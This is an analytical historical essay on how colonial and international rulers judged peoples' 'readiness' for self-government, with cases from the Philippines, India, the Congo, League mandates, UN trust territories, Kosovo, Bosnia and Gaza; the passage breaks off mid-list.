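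Weeks was right that the islands were in danger. De Veyra and Gabaldon were badly wrong when they assured Harding that a new treaty among the Pacific powers had removed any fear of Japan. But the danger justified withholding independence only if American rule would keep the islands safe, and Japan conquered them in 1942 while they were still under American rule.

A defender of delay can say that a refusal is easy to reverse next year, whereas a ruler who has left cannot easily come back. This is a good reason to wait once, if the judge expects to learn something, but it is dangerous as a habit. Let a be the harm of giving power to an unfit people, and suppose that withholding it from a fit people does a tenth of that harm each year. Suppose also that every year the judge puts the probability of fitness at 0.9. If he considers only one year's delay at a time, he will refuse every year, because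 he needs a probability of about 0.91 to hand over power. After twenty-five years, the expected harm of his refusals is 2.25a, compared with 0.1a if he had handed over power at the start.

The rule leaves out a lot. A conscientious official may count the people's losses as his own, and if he does, he will set a lower standard. But he has to estimate those losses as an outsider, and Weeks's letter suggests how easily he can underestimate them.

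### The date that Congress set in 1934

Filipino leaders sent delegations to Washington almost every year from 1919 to 1933. Churchill thinks they might well have won an independence bill in 1924 if the Coolidge administration had not sidetracked it, partly by having an ally offer more autonomy as a compromise. Some American officials doubted that the leaders really wanted independence, and Churchill found that some did seem to shrink from it when it came close. American politicians also wavered. Churchill reports a saying that the Democrats were afraid to do what they had said they would do, and the Republicans were afraid to say what they would do.

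The Depression finally led Congress to act on Philippine independence, which American farmers and labour groups were campaigning for. The bill that followed dealt with sugar quotas and immigration as well as sovereignty. Manuel Quezon, the dominant Filipino politician of the time, complained that it was "a tariff bill directed against our products" and an immigration bill directed against Filipino workers.

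In January 1933, President Hoover vetoed a bill that would have made the Philippines independent after ten years. Hoover (1933) wrote in *Veto of a Bill Providing for the Independence of the Philippine Islands* that the islanders already had as much "ordered liberty" as any people in the world, although they lacked a separate nationality. TIME's *Philippine Veto* reports that he expected economic and social chaos to follow, with a probable breakdown in government. He suggested letting the Filipinos vote on independence in fifteen or twenty years instead, according to the Evening Post's *The Philippines* (1933).

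The House overrode the veto on the day he issued it, and the Senate followed four days later by 66 votes to 26, according to Voteview's *72nd Congress > Senate > Vote 232* (1933).

The Filipinos then rejected the law. Quezon objected to the American military bases and to the powers the president would keep during the transition. Churchill describes a meeting at which Senator Joseph Robinson told Quezon that he evidently did not want independence and ought to say so. In Churchill's view, Quezon did want it if it meant that Filipinos would run their own affairs. In March 1934 Congress revived the law without the army bases and left the naval bases for later negotiation. The Senate approved it by 68 votes to 8, and the Philippine Legislature accepted it unanimously on 1 May. The law set a ten-year transition, and independence came in 1946.

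By then Filipinos had gained thirteen more years of practice since the Wood-Forbes report, and they held nearly every government post except the most senior ones. Their case for fitness may well have been stronger. But Congress went ahead without waiting for anyone to certify that they had mastered their powers, even though the president was predicting a collapse. Many American farmers and workers now thought that keeping the islands hurt them, and the islands had come to look like a military liability. In the illustration's terms, b had risen, which lowered the bar.

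Churchill credits the Filipino delegations and an American "anti-colonial conscience" as well as self-interest, and she agrees with the historian Theodore Friend that economic interests could not have passed the law alone. A London newspaper took a harsher view in 1931, writing that the Filipinos had "been given the sack" rather than won their independence.

### Parliament as sole judge of India

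The British government kept more control over the judging. In the preamble to *An Act to Make Further Provision*, the Government of India Act of 1919, the UK Parliament promised the gradual development of self-governing institutions and eventually "responsible government" within the empire. But the time and manner of each advance "can be determined only by Parliament". The Jones Act, by contrast, at least named a condition that Filipinos could claim to have met.

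The preamble, read aloud in a Lords debate (Hansard, 1935), also set out what would guide Parliament: the co-operation it received from Indians to whom it gave new responsibilities, and how far it found that "confidence can be reposed in their sense of responsibility". This test measured willingness to co-operate with British rule at least as much as ability to govern without it, since a people can be able to govern itself and still refuse to co-operate with a foreign government. An Indian who boycotted the new councils because he thought India was ready for full self-rule gave Parliament a reason to find India unready.

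Some years later the British government appointed a commission under Sir John Simon to report on how the reforms had worked. None of its members was Indian. This followed from the preamble, which made Parliament the only judge, so the commission was made up of members of Parliament. The Indian National Congress boycotted it, and protesters met it with black flags. Indian politicians also responded by drafting a constitution. The draft, produced in 1928 by a committee under Motilal Nehru, claimed for India the same standing as self-governing dominions such as Canada. It failed to win over many Muslim leaders, a serious weakness, but it still showed more about Indians' political abilities than a count of how many had co-operated with Simon.

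When Parliament replaced the 1919 Act in 1935, the government chose to keep the old preamble. The Attorney General, Sir Thomas Inskip, moved an amendment in the Commons that April to preserve it (Hansard 1935). A few months later, a peer in the Lords wanted the main part of the preamble to appear in the new act as well as remain in effect.

### Judging one's own cause

An imperial government deciding whether its own rule should end is judging its own cause, which an old principle of law forbids. The principle applies to honest judges as well as corrupt ones, because an honest judge may not notice how his interest has affected his decision, and the other side has no good reason to trust that decision even if it is correct.

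The people ruled are also an interested party. Quezon stood to gain a great deal from Philippine independence, and politicians who had built careers on demanding it were unlikely to report that the country was unready. That is a fair reason to doubt what they said about the courts or the bank, but the tutor's position is different because he is claiming power over somebody else. When a man asks a court to take control of his neighbour's affairs, he has to prove his case and does not get to decide it himself. The neighbour does not have to find an impartial witness to his own sanity to keep control of his affairs.

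A ruling power that wanted others to trust its verdict on a people's fitness could let outsiders decide, an approach the League of Nations later tried when it set conditions for ending a mandate. Outsiders have interests too, and many of the League's leading members had colonies of their own. The ruling power could also define the test in advance and promise not to change it. That would have answered Kalaw's complaint that the meaning of "stable government" kept shifting, but somebody would still have had to decide whether the Philippines had passed.

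If the date of independence is fixed, no one has to judge whether the country is ready, but the date may arrive when the country is in a bad state. This happened in the Philippines, where the war had done enormous damage by 1946. An examiner might well have recommended a few more years, but the United States left on schedule. In 1922, Kalaw had ended his reply to the Wood-Forbes mission by wishing that it had made "even an approximate guess" at how many more years it wanted.

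## Why the verdict kept being postponed

Kalaw asked for a specific number of years because people can hold a government to one. The Congolese had no such deadline until 1960. No outside body could order Belgium to leave the Congo, and until 1957 the Congolese had no vote they could use to press it. A government in that position can put off leaving for decades without ever deciding to stay, because under a fitness test it can usually find a respectable reason to wait longer.

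### Four ways to put off an answer

A ruler can add a requirement when the people meets the last one. General Wood did this in the Philippines, where his idea of a stable government grew to include hospitals and a common language. In the Congo, Belgian officials had set many of their requirements in advance. According to *The Belgian Congo*, an account of the colony, they meant to produce a literate population before they thought about educating an elite. A long apprenticeship in consultative councils would then prepare the way for democratic institutions at "some remote date".

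By the 1950s the Congo had a small elite, the évolués, who had been to mission secondary schools or held junior posts in offices. But Auguste Buisseret, who became minister for the colonies in 1954, also wanted a middle class. *Belgian Administration in the Congo* (Brausch, 1961), written by a former official in the colony, reports that Buisseret thought he needed a stable body of self-employed people before he could grant political responsibility. Figures for 1956 put the number of self-employed Africans at 17,781, or about one in 760 of the population. Because nobody can say when such a class is large enough, a minister could use this condition to keep postponing the decision.

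Buisseret may well have been sincere, since he arranged loans and training courses for African traders. He told American journalists in 1954 that economic and social progress had to come before political reform. But this sequence left the use of power until last, and if Kant and Macaulay were right, people would learn most about self-rule by using power.

A ruler can treat both resistance and quiet as reasons for delay. The Government of India Act 1919 made Indians' co-operation part of the test, so a boycott counted against them. In the Congo, the people's quiet seemed to show that they wanted nothing more. Visiting journalists described a country "where everybody seems to be happy", and in 1955 a writer in the London *Statist* suggested that Belgium might have a message for the other colonial powers. Claude de Mestral's article *The Belgian Congo* described "general contentment" there.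 Weiss (2012) recalls in *The Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later* that the Belgian public and Parliament kept hearing that the Congolese were happy subjects.

The colonial government had helped produce this quiet. Tödt (2021) reports in *Centrifugal forces of decolonization (1957–1960)* that *Congo*, the colony's first African-run weekly newspaper, openly criticized colonial rule, and the government revoked its licence after three months. The government closed a second paper, *Quinze*, after a few issues, jailed one of its writers without trial and deported its editor. ABAKO, an association of the Bakongo people of the lower Congo, complained that the colony had earned the name "empire of silence".

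Most people in Belgium learned that something was wrong in the Congo in January 1959, when the authorities stopped an ABAKO meeting in Leopoldville, the capital, and at least 49 people died in the riots that followed. A people ruled like this has no good way to show that it is ready, because it seems content to wait if it keeps quiet and unfit to govern if it riots.

Rulers sometimes treated their own failure to educate a people as evidence that the people were not ready to rule themselves. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty gives the example of the Indian Franchise Committee of 1931 in *Provincializing Europe* (2000). Its members, several of them Indian, agreed that every adult should ideally have the vote, but they thought widespread illiteracy was a very large obstacle. By then the British had governed much of India for well over a century and had decided how much of its revenue to spend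 on schools. Illiteracy does make it harder for voters to check what politicians tell them, but if it is also a reason for the ruler to stay, the ruler can stay longer by teaching slowly. Less than twenty years later, independent India gave every adult the vote, although most still could not read.

Finally, a ruler can affirm the goal of self-rule without setting a date. In 1956 the Belgian Socialists, who were then in government, published a programme for the Congo that de Mestral quotes. They wanted elected assemblies in the towns first, and in the provinces "at a later stage". Expert commissions had been discussing town elections since 1948, but the government did not enact them until March 1957, and at first held them in only three cities. Because the government had set no timetable, critics could call it slow but could not show that it was late. Even the governor general, Léon Pétillon,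 had been asking Brussels for a detailed account of the colony's political future.

### Van Bilsen's thirty years

In December 1955 Jef Van Bilsen, a Belgian professor who had once worked as a journalist in the Congo, published a thirty-year plan for the political emancipation of Belgian Africa. *Voorbode van een nieuwe tijd* (Mantels 2005) calls it the first plea for a cautious but firm policy aimed at independence. Many Belgians laughed at him for raising the subject at all, though thirty years looks slow now.

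As de Mestral summarizes the plan, Van Bilsen pointed out that Belgian rule had so far produced no doctors, engineers, senior civil servants or army officers. He did not blame the Congolese for this lack of training, and he suggested that Belgium ask the United Nations to help speed up the work. He expected the Congo to become a federation that would be federated with Belgium. His plan required Belgium to allow the Congolese the usual democratic freedoms.

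Two groups of Congolese responded in 1956. A patient, moderate manifesto in *Conscience Africaine*, a Leopoldville newspaper, expressed trust that the Belgians would do what was right once they saw it. It rejected violence and even political parties, but insisted that Belgian rule would not last forever. A month later ABAKO replied that the Congolese must have their freedom "today" and not in thirty years. It also asked how anyone could take part in governing a country while avoiding politics.

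ABAKO agreed with Van Bilsen on one important point, that political maturity often comes before the ability to administer. Fitness tests tend to treat the two as one. A people may know what it wants from a government, and be able to choose and dismiss one, before it has enough engineers and accountants of its own. It can hire foreign accountants in the meantime, as many independent states do.

The forecasts for the Congo changed very quickly at the end.

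| When | Who made the forecast or plan | Expected independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Belgian colonial policymakers | 1985 |
| 1955 | Van Bilsen | About 1985 |
| End of 1959 | Belgian government | About 1965 |
| Early 1960 | Belgian and Congolese delegates in Brussels | 30 June 1960 |

Tödt reports that the policymakers of 1946 chose 1985 because it would be the centenary of the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium had run as his private domain. The anniversary had nothing to do with whether the Congolese were fit to rule themselves. The forecast was wrong because the Belgians lost control of the timing, so the error does not prove that anyone was stalling.

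The forecasts did affect training, however, because a long forecast makes slow training look sensible. Suppose an officer needs twenty years to rise from lieutenant to colonel. An official who expected to leave in 1985 could think in 1955 that he had ten years before he needed to commission the first lieutenant. If independence comes early, the people will be less prepared than they would have been under a shorter forecast.

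### The Congo in 1960

The Belgian government invited Congolese leaders to a conference in Brussels in January 1960. Most of the Belgian delegates expected them to quarrel, according to Weiss, but they formed a common front and demanded immediate independence. Belgium wanted to keep control of finance, defence and foreign affairs, according to AfricaMuseum, the Belgian museum of Central Africa, and proposed that the two countries share a king. But it badly wanted to avoid a war like the one France was fighting in Algeria, so it agreed to hand over power on 30 June without waiting for a finding that the Congolese were fit to rule themselves.

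Weiss thinks many writers give a very false impression when they repeat that the Congo had only sixteen university graduates at independence. About three thousand Congolese had attended Catholic seminaries, where they studied Latin and Greek, and he considers their education better than an average American bachelor's degree. More than five hundred were priests. But the Church's largely Belgian leadership forbade priests to take political or administrative posts, so some of the most respected men in the country could not help to run it. Several former seminarians did become leading politicians, including Joseph Kasavubu of ABAKO.

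Secular higher education had barely begun. The Catholic university of Lovanium had 33 students in its first year, 1954–55, and 11 of them were Congolese, according to the online encyclopedia EHNE. At independence there were no Congolese doctors, lawyers or engineers. By 1958 the colony had more than 86,000 hospital beds and, in Brausch's judgement, the best-developed medical services in Africa, but the Belgians had not taught the Congolese to run a hospital. They could train people well when they wanted to. One mining company's free evening classes helped Congolese workers rise through some twenty-one pay grades, and average attendance was above 90 per cent.

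The shortage of experience was probably worse than the shortage of degrees. Weiss points out that the government had kept educated Congolese in low positions, so they had never directed the offices they were about to take over. Global Black History, a popular website, counts three Congolese in the top three grades of the civil service in 1959, against 4,872 Belgians. Those exact numbers need better support, but they fit Weiss's account. In *The Belgian Congo (II) Towards Independence*, Patrice Lumumba, soon to be prime minister, admitted to the journalist Colin Legum that "we simply have not got enough people to fill all the posts." Legum wrote just before independence that nobody was optimistic, and that it would be a miracle if the new leaders avoided a major tragedy.

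Four days after the Congo became independent, almost the whole army mutinied. Nearly all the Belgian civil servants fled, leaving ministries that nobody knew how to run. A week later the rich mining province of Katanga declared itself independent. The United Nations sent a large peacekeeping force, and rebels later conquered half the country. Perhaps 100,000 people had died by the time the fighting ended in 1965, and the army commander, Joseph-Désiré Mobutu, was in power as a dictator.

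A defender of tutelage can fairly say that readiness mattered in the Congo. A state needs soldiers who will obey it and officials who can pay them, and the new state lost both within days of independence. Even if a people can always learn to govern afterwards, the Congolese suffered while doing so.

But the Belgians were responsible for much of what was missing. They had never promoted a Congolese soldier to officer before independence, and Weiss thinks this failure may have been the greatest harm done by the hasty transfer. Belgium could have begun promoting officers long before anybody set a date. Congolese inexperience does not fully explain the Katanga crisis either. The Belgian Parliament changed the constitution so that a pro-Belgian party could form the provincial government there, and Belgium supported the secession. More than half of Katanga's voters had backed parties that strongly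 opposed secession.

Even the divisions among the Congolese came partly from the way Belgium had ruled them. When town elections finally came, the colony had no political parties, and the best-organized groups were associations based on region or ethnicity. ABAKO won 130 of the 170 council seats in Leopoldville. In West Africa, by contrast, nationalists had usually spent years in a common struggle, and in most places they had combined into one party before independence. Weiss thinks the lack of time for this may have harmed the Congo more than the mutiny did.

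Weiss was elated by the Brussels agreement in 1960. Fifty years later he suspected that the Congolese would have been far better off if Belgium had kept control for a few more years. He would once have condemned that thought as imperialist, so his change of mind deserves some weight. But he was imagining a short transition in which Congolese rose quickly through the army and administration, and he says that by the end of 1959 Belgium could not return to its old policies. Belgium might not have been able to keep control anyway. In the Bakongo country west of the capital, people were boycotting the courts and markets, and colonial administration had collapsed.

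The Congo shows both that readiness mattered and that tutelage had failed to prepare people. A few more years would have helped if Belgium had used them to promote Congolese, but it could have done that in the 1940s and 1950s. More years of the previous policy would have left Belgian officers still in charge of the army.

### The waiting room

Chakrabarty argues that Mill sent Indians and Africans to "an imaginary waiting room of history". In Mill's view, all peoples were travelling to the same place, but some would arrive earlier than others, and the rest had to learn to wait. Chakrabarty calls the thinking behind this view historicism. A historicist understands a thing by its place in a course of development, and in the colonial version that course ran "first in Europe, then elsewhere". On this view, a Bengali peasant in 1900 was living at an earlier point in history than a London clerk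 in the same year.

Chakrabarty concedes that this theory was not unreasonable, given its definition of political modernity. A European could always reasonably say that some people were less modern than others and needed a period of preparation. The theory makes a poor test of fitness for the same reason: a ruler who measures a colony's distance from Europe can always find some distance left, and the theory doesn't specify how small that distance must be before the colony is ready to rule itself.

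Twentieth-century nationalists who were told "not yet" demanded self-rule immediately. Chakrabarty writes that they needed mass support, so they brought peasants and unskilled workers into politics, people whom a nineteenth-century liberal would have considered hopelessly unprepared. Mill had held that universal teaching must come before universal voting, but India gave every adult the vote first. Nationalist leaders still often told peasants that they had much to learn, and Chakrabarty thinks the Indian state still spends much of its time trying to educate them into citizens. At elections, however, it treats every adult as already able to choose.

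A demand for self-rule "now" can mean that the people has already passed the test. Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan, later India's first vice president, came close to saying this when he told the assembly writing the constitution that Indians had had a republican tradition "from the beginning of our history". But this answer accepts the test, which a people with a less convenient history might fail. The demand can also mean that nobody else is entitled to set the test. Kasavubu took this position when he told Legum that his people would refuse to go back under colonial rule, even if ending it meant "a period of tribal wars and bloodshed". Without claiming that the Congo was ready, he argued that the risk belonged to the Congolese, although many of those who later died had no say in how their leaders ran that risk.

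### Resolution 1514

In December 1960, less than six months after the mutiny, the UN General Assembly rejected "not yet" as a reason for keeping colonies. The *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), or resolution 1514, provides that inadequate "political, economic, social or educational preparedness" should never serve "as a pretext for delaying independence". It also calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations", which makes it hard for a colonial government to argue that genuine unreadiness, unlike a mere pretext, still justified delay.

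The preamble also reinterpreted unrest, attributing the growing conflicts in dependent territories to the denial of freedom there. On that reading, a riot in a colony is evidence against the ruler rather than evidence that the people are immature.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had brought the subject to the Assembly in September with a draft that demanded independence for all colonies "forthwith". Forty-three Asian and African states, including India, the Philippines and the Congo, proposed their own text, partly to keep decolonization from becoming another quarrel between East and West. The Congo's recent disaster came up often in the debate, as the United Nations summary shows, but the sponsors who mentioned it mostly complained that former rulers were still interfering.

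Before the final vote, the Soviet Union tried to add a deadline of the end of 1961 for every colony's independence. The Assembly rejected this by 47 votes to 29, with 22 abstentions, then adopted the Asian and African text with no votes against. The text ruled out unpreparedness as an excuse for delay but set no date for completing the transfer of power. That leaves room for a short transition of the kind Weiss had in mind, provided the ruler starts handing over power at once, but a reluctant ruler could try to prolong it.

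Nine states abstained: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, Spain, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They gave some of their reasons in the debate. The British delegate said that Britain already regarded colonialism, in the sense of permanent subjection, as out of date, and that some 500 million people had gained their freedom from British rule since 1939. He thought it would be hard to improve on the Charter, under which governments are to develop self-government according to each territory's circumstances. Australia agreed that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase. It said that without Australian efforts, the people of eastern New Guinea, where the terrain made everything difficult, would have had no immediate hope of self-government. New Zealand shared this general view but voted for the resolution.

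The American delegate wanted to "plan soundly" for what would replace colonial rule and accused the Soviet Union of running a new and worse colonial system. He also praised the draft for condemning colonialism in all its manifestations, so his speech does not really explain why his country abstained.

Australia may have been right about how much work New Guinea needed. But Australia also decided when that work was finished, and the resolution was meant to stop rulers from using that power to stay. Its supporters could believe that some colonies would suffer from becoming independent too early and still expect more harm from letting each ruler decide when to leave.

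Britain had a different worry about small territories, which was that separate statehood might not suit all of them. It governed 29 with fewer than a million people each, including 14 with fewer than 100,000. That is a question about what kind of independence people want, and they can answer it without proving their maturity. The American delegate suggested consulting them through free elections, and said that Puerto Ricans had already chosen self-government in association with the United States over full independence.

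## Tests of readiness under international supervision

Resolution 1514 called on colonial governments to stop using unreadiness as a reason to stay. Since 1920, international organizations had been trying the milder remedy of having outsiders monitor the ruling power and advise on when it should leave. Later bodies added written conditions, or a date on which their own rule would end. An outside judge should help with the judgement premise, and a fixed date should help ensure that the ruler leaves. How much these measures helped in practice depended on what the outsiders could find out and whether anyone had to obey them.

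### Mandates and the Commission in Geneva

Article 22 of the League Covenant divided the former Turkish and German territories into three classes, which officials came to call A, B and C. Class A contained Iraq, Palestine, and Syria with Lebanon. The League provisionally recognized these as independent nations that still needed advice from a mandatory, the state in charge of the territory. The mandatory governed directly in class B, which contained most of Germany's African colonies. In class C, which contained South West Africa and some Pacific islands, it could apply its own laws as if the territory were part of its own country.

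The text that the United Nations reprints lists small size, sparse population and closeness to the mandatory among the reasons for the third class of mandates. South West Africa, for example, bordered South Africa, its mandatory. None of these reasons is an incapacity that teaching could remove.

Each mandatory sent an annual report to the League's Council. A Permanent Mandates Commission of appointed experts examined the reports and advised the Council on them. The Commission could not visit a territory and did not hear petitioners in person. Inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments.

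According to the minutes of the Commission's June 1931 session, its Spanish member, Palacios, reported on a memorandum from the Arab Executive Committee in Palestine, whose president wanted a government responsible to an elected council. Palacios acknowledged the force of some of the arguments but thought a special examination unnecessary because the Commission was already discussing the same subjects in its review of Palestine. He classed the president's demand to end the mandate as incompatible with the mandate's terms.

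Petitioners from Aleppo asked the League to send a commission of enquiry to Syria. Sakenobe, the Japanese member of the League's Permanent Mandates Commission, recommended no action because the Mandates Commission had satisfied itself about their main complaint the year before, with the help of Henri Ponsot, the French high commissioner.

The members read the reports closely. When Britain told them it had spent more than £9 million in Palestine since 1921, they noticed that its latest report showed none of this money going to anything except soldiers and police, and they asked for a breakdown. They also welcomed a British promise of a legislative council for Palestine, which Britain never set up. A supervisor with these powers can embarrass a government, which has some value, but cannot force it to leave.

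### Iraq and the conditions of 1931

The League wrote a general test of readiness because Britain wanted to give up its mandate over Iraq. On 4 November 1929 Britain announced that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932. Ten weeks later the Council asked the Commission what conditions a territory should meet before its mandate could end.

The Commission answered in June 1931 that a people's fitness to stand alone was "a question of fact and not of principle", which observers could settle only by watching the territory for long enough. It proposed that the territory must have:

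1. a settled government and an administration able to keep essential services running;
2. the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
3. the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
4. enough money for the normal needs of government;
5. laws and courts that give equal and regular justice to all.

The new state would also have to give the League guarantees. One protected racial, linguistic and religious minorities. Most of the others protected outsiders, including foreigners with legal privileges, missionaries, and anyone who had acquired rights under the mandate. The guarantees for outsiders drew heavily on the old standard of civilization.

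Kalaw would have found these conditions an improvement on "a stable government", because the Commission wrote them down before anyone applied them. But the Commission gave no figures, and few small states could be sure of meeting the second condition if a great power attacked them. The Commission mentioned political liberty in its introduction, yet none of the five conditions requires elections or depends on what the inhabitants want.

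In the Philippines and the Congo, the worry was that a ruler who gained by staying would set the standard for readiness too high. Britain had the opposite interest in Iraq. Under a treaty signed in 1930, it would keep air bases there and a military alliance after the mandate ended. The Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932* outlines the historian Susan Pedersen's account, in which Britain reached an agreement with nationalist elites that let it retain crucial economic concessions and military rights and escape irritating international scrutiny. Like the judge in the earlier illustration, Britain had to weigh the consequences of each decision. It now had much to lose by withholding independence and little to lose by granting it, so a fairly low chance that Iraq was fit would be enough.

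The Commission was more sceptical than Britain, but it depended on Britain for most of what it knew about Iraq. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, told its June 1931 session that if Iraq proved unworthy of the members' confidence, the moral responsibility would be Britain's. At the same session, the Commission considered petitions about Iraq's minorities and advised the Council to tell Britain not to relax its supervision of their situation. It added that the League would protect minorities more zealously if it was convinced of their loyalty to the Iraqi state. Iraq then signed a declaration guaranteeing minority rights, and the League admitted it on 3 October 1932.

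In August 1933 Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrians, members of a Christian minority, in and around the northern village of Simele. The army had just been fighting armed Assyrians who had crossed back from Syria. Estimates of the dead range from about six hundred to three thousand. Iraq's guarantee was still in force, but the League had nobody in the country who could make the army respect it.

On any serious reading of the third and fifth conditions, Iraq had not met them. But a longer mandate might not have protected the Assyrians. Britain had recruited many of them as soldiers, which made other Iraqis distrust them, and it might have continued to recruit them. Long experience of independence did not guarantee protection for minorities either. In the same year, Germany, which then had a permanent seat on the League's Council, was driving Jews out of its civil service.

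Syria was under the same system, with France as the mandatory power. In June 1931 the French representative told the Commission that the mandate there would end at "a not very distant date". France signed a treaty of independence with Syria in 1936 but never ratified it, and its last troops left in 1946. Nobody had shown that Syrians were less fit than Iraqis. Of the fourteen mandated territories, only Iraq became independent while the League still supervised them, and it was the one whose mandatory power, Britain, had asked to end the mandate.

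### Visiting missions and Tanganyika

After 1945 the United Nations took over most of the remaining mandates as trust territories and gave itself better ways to monitor them. Inhabitants could now petition it directly and speak before it in New York, and its missions visited the territories every few years.

The supervising bodies changed as well. AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, recounts a comparison of them by Judge van Wyk, whom South Africa had appointed to the International Court of Justice for a case about South West Africa. He pointed out that independent experts had advised the League's Council, whereas government representatives sat on the Trusteeship Council. The League's Council also had to be unanimous, while the General Assembly could decide by majority. He concluded that South Africa could not be expected to accept supervision on the new terms.

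Van Wyk had a point about the experts, because diplomats have to follow their governments' instructions. But a unanimity rule suits a government that wants nothing to change. The new system was also hardly biased against the administering states, since the Charter divided the Trusteeship Council's seats equally between them and states that administered no trust territories.

In 1951 the British, who had governed Tanganyika since the First World War, moved some three thousand Meru people off their land to make room for European ranches. Kirilo Japhet went to New York the next year to petition the United Nations on their behalf. The United Nations did not get the land back for them, but the campaign gave people in Tanganyika practice in raising money, choosing a spokesman and arguing a case against their government.

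A visiting mission toured Tanganyika in 1954, a few weeks after nationalists founded the Tanganyika African National Union. The mission suggested that the territory could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain objected to any timetable and preferred to give Africans, Asians and Europeans equal numbers of seats in the legislature, although Africans made up nearly the whole population. Julius Nyerere, the party's president, travelled to New York in 1955 to speak in favour of the mission's report.

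As late as January 1959, British ministers and officials were thinking of independence for Tanganyika in about 1970. Nyerere's party won 70 of the 71 elected seats in 1960, and the country became independent on 9 December 1961. That was at least thirteen years earlier than under the timetable Britain had rejected as too fast.

The United Nations mission gave Nyerere a date to argue over and a respectable platform, but it probably did less to bring Tanganyika's independence forward than his party's success and Britain's declining wish to hold on to East Africa. The neighbouring British territories of Uganda and Kenya became independent in 1962 and 1963, even though neither was a trust territory.

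Tanganyika became independent without anyone certifying that it was ready. Its army mutinied in January 1964, and Nyerere had to ask for British troops to suppress it. He made the country a one-party state in 1965. That was disappointing for anyone who had hoped trusteeship would produce a liberal democracy, but the country did not collapse and the army did not take power.

The United Nations set a deadline for independence at the outset for only one trust territory, Somaliland, which it gave back to Italy to administer for ten years. Italy therefore had to plan schools and promotions around a known date, while an advisory council from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines observed. Somalia became independent on time in 1960, but meeting the deadline did not ensure that elected government would last. A military coup overthrew the government in 1969.

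### Kosovo, Bosnia and East Timor

In the 1990s international bodies themselves began to govern or oversee places after wars. Nobody involved expected to keep a colony, which partly removed the problem of self-interest, but officials still had reasons to fear being blamed for leaving too soon.

The United Nations took over the government of Kosovo in 1999, after NATO's bombing campaign forced out the Serbian army and police. Most people there were Albanians who wanted independence, while Serbia regarded the province as its own. In 2002 Michael Steiner, who led the UN administration, announced a policy of "standards before status". Kosovo would have to meet a list of standards before anyone discussed whether it could be independent. The final list had eight parts, including working democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement and the return of refugees.

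The Simele massacre showed that the safety of minorities was a serious condition to set. But in Kosovo, the test gave Serb leaders who opposed independence a reason to boycott its institutions, since a boycott could keep Kosovo from meeting the standards. Albanian politicians were supposed to make unpopular concessions in return for talks that might not give them what they wanted.

In March 2004 Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Nineteen people died, and about four thousand fled their homes. The violence persuaded many diplomats that delaying a decision on Kosovo's status was dangerous, although under the logic of the policy it should have postponed one. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat reviewing the situation for the United Nations, reported in 2005 that progress on the standards was uneven but that talks on status should begin anyway. Kosovo declared independence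 in February 2008, and Serbia still does not recognize it.

Those judging Kosovo's readiness may well have been right to give up the test, since the uncertainty over its status was itself deterring investors and worsening the conflict. But they changed their minds after a riot, and people elsewhere could conclude that violence can get such a test dropped.

Bosnia's test has lasted much longer. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace, and from 1997 this official could impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. The Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international bodies, supervises the office. The Board planned to close the office in June 2007, postponed this by a year, and in February 2008 replaced the date with a list of requirements known as "5+2".

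The five objectives are to settle who owns state property, settle who owns military property, complete the arrangements for the disputed district of Brčko, make the state's finances sustainable and entrench the rule of law. The first of the two conditions was an association agreement with the European Union, which Bosnia signed in June 2008. The second is a favourable assessment by the Steering Board, so the office will stay open until the Board is satisfied, even if Bosnia completes everything else.

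More than eighteen years later the list is still in force. *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's account of the Security Council's October 2026 debate, states that the office's latest report found no progress on the objectives and conditions. The last High Representative, Christian Schmidt, had resigned in June under pressure from the Trump administration. According to Mondo's *Savjet bezbjednosti UN*, the Steering Board could not agree on a successor, and Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, was filling the post. One proposal was for an independent review of the office and of progress on the list.

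The government of Republika Srpska, one of Bosnia's two largely self-governing parts, wants the office closed at once. In its report to the Security Council, which ATV's *Влада Српске* summarizes, it claims that nobody can complete the list and that the list will therefore keep the office open forever. It accuses Bosniak parties of blocking completion because they see the High Representative as an ally.

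This government has a strong stake in the matter. RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* (2026) reports that it also wants to annul the laws that High Representatives have imposed, and that Crishock accuses it of obstructing state institutions in ways that could in practice separate it from Bosnia. Its complaint about the list could still be right, even if Crishock's accusation is true. When rival parties must all agree before a condition can be met, any one of them can prolong the test, whether it wants the High Representative to stay or the state to fail.

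The governments judging readiness also disagree. In *KRAJ OHR "SVIRA" I AMERIKA*, a report of the debate in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, China's delegate argues that these were special arrangements for a special period and should not become permanent. Russia wanted the post abolished without further conditions, while Britain and France defended it. Tammy Bruce, for the United States, said that success for a High Representative might mean working to abolish his own job. Novosti presents this as American support for closing the office, but in the words it quotes, she gives no date and does not promise to drop the list. If the office closes soon, American impatience may be a bigger reason than anything on the list.

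Indonesia had occupied East Timor since 1975, and in August 1999 about 78 per cent of voters there chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then destroyed much of the country. The United Nations governed it from October 1999 with almost unlimited powers, but did not require it to pass a test of readiness before independence, because voters had already chosen it. The East Timorese elected an assembly in 2001 to write a constitution, and the country became independent on 20 May 2002.

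Two and a half years was a short time to build a state from ruins in East Timor. In 2006 soldiers and police fought each other in the capital, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. The elected government invited foreign troops back, and the United Nations sent another large mission, which stayed until the end of 2012. A defender of tutelage can fairly call this evidence that the first mission left too early. But it also weakens one of the better arguments for tutelage, that a ruler who has left cannot easily return, because the foreigners came back to help and did not need to rule the country again.

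### Resolution 2803 and Gaza

On 17 November 2025 the Security Council endorsed an American plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025) welcomes a Board of Peace, with President Trump as chairman, as a transitional administration. It also authorizes an International Stabilization Force. The resolution sets out a path towards Palestinian self-rule with several stages:

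1. A committee of Palestinian technocrats runs daily services in Gaza under the Board's supervision.
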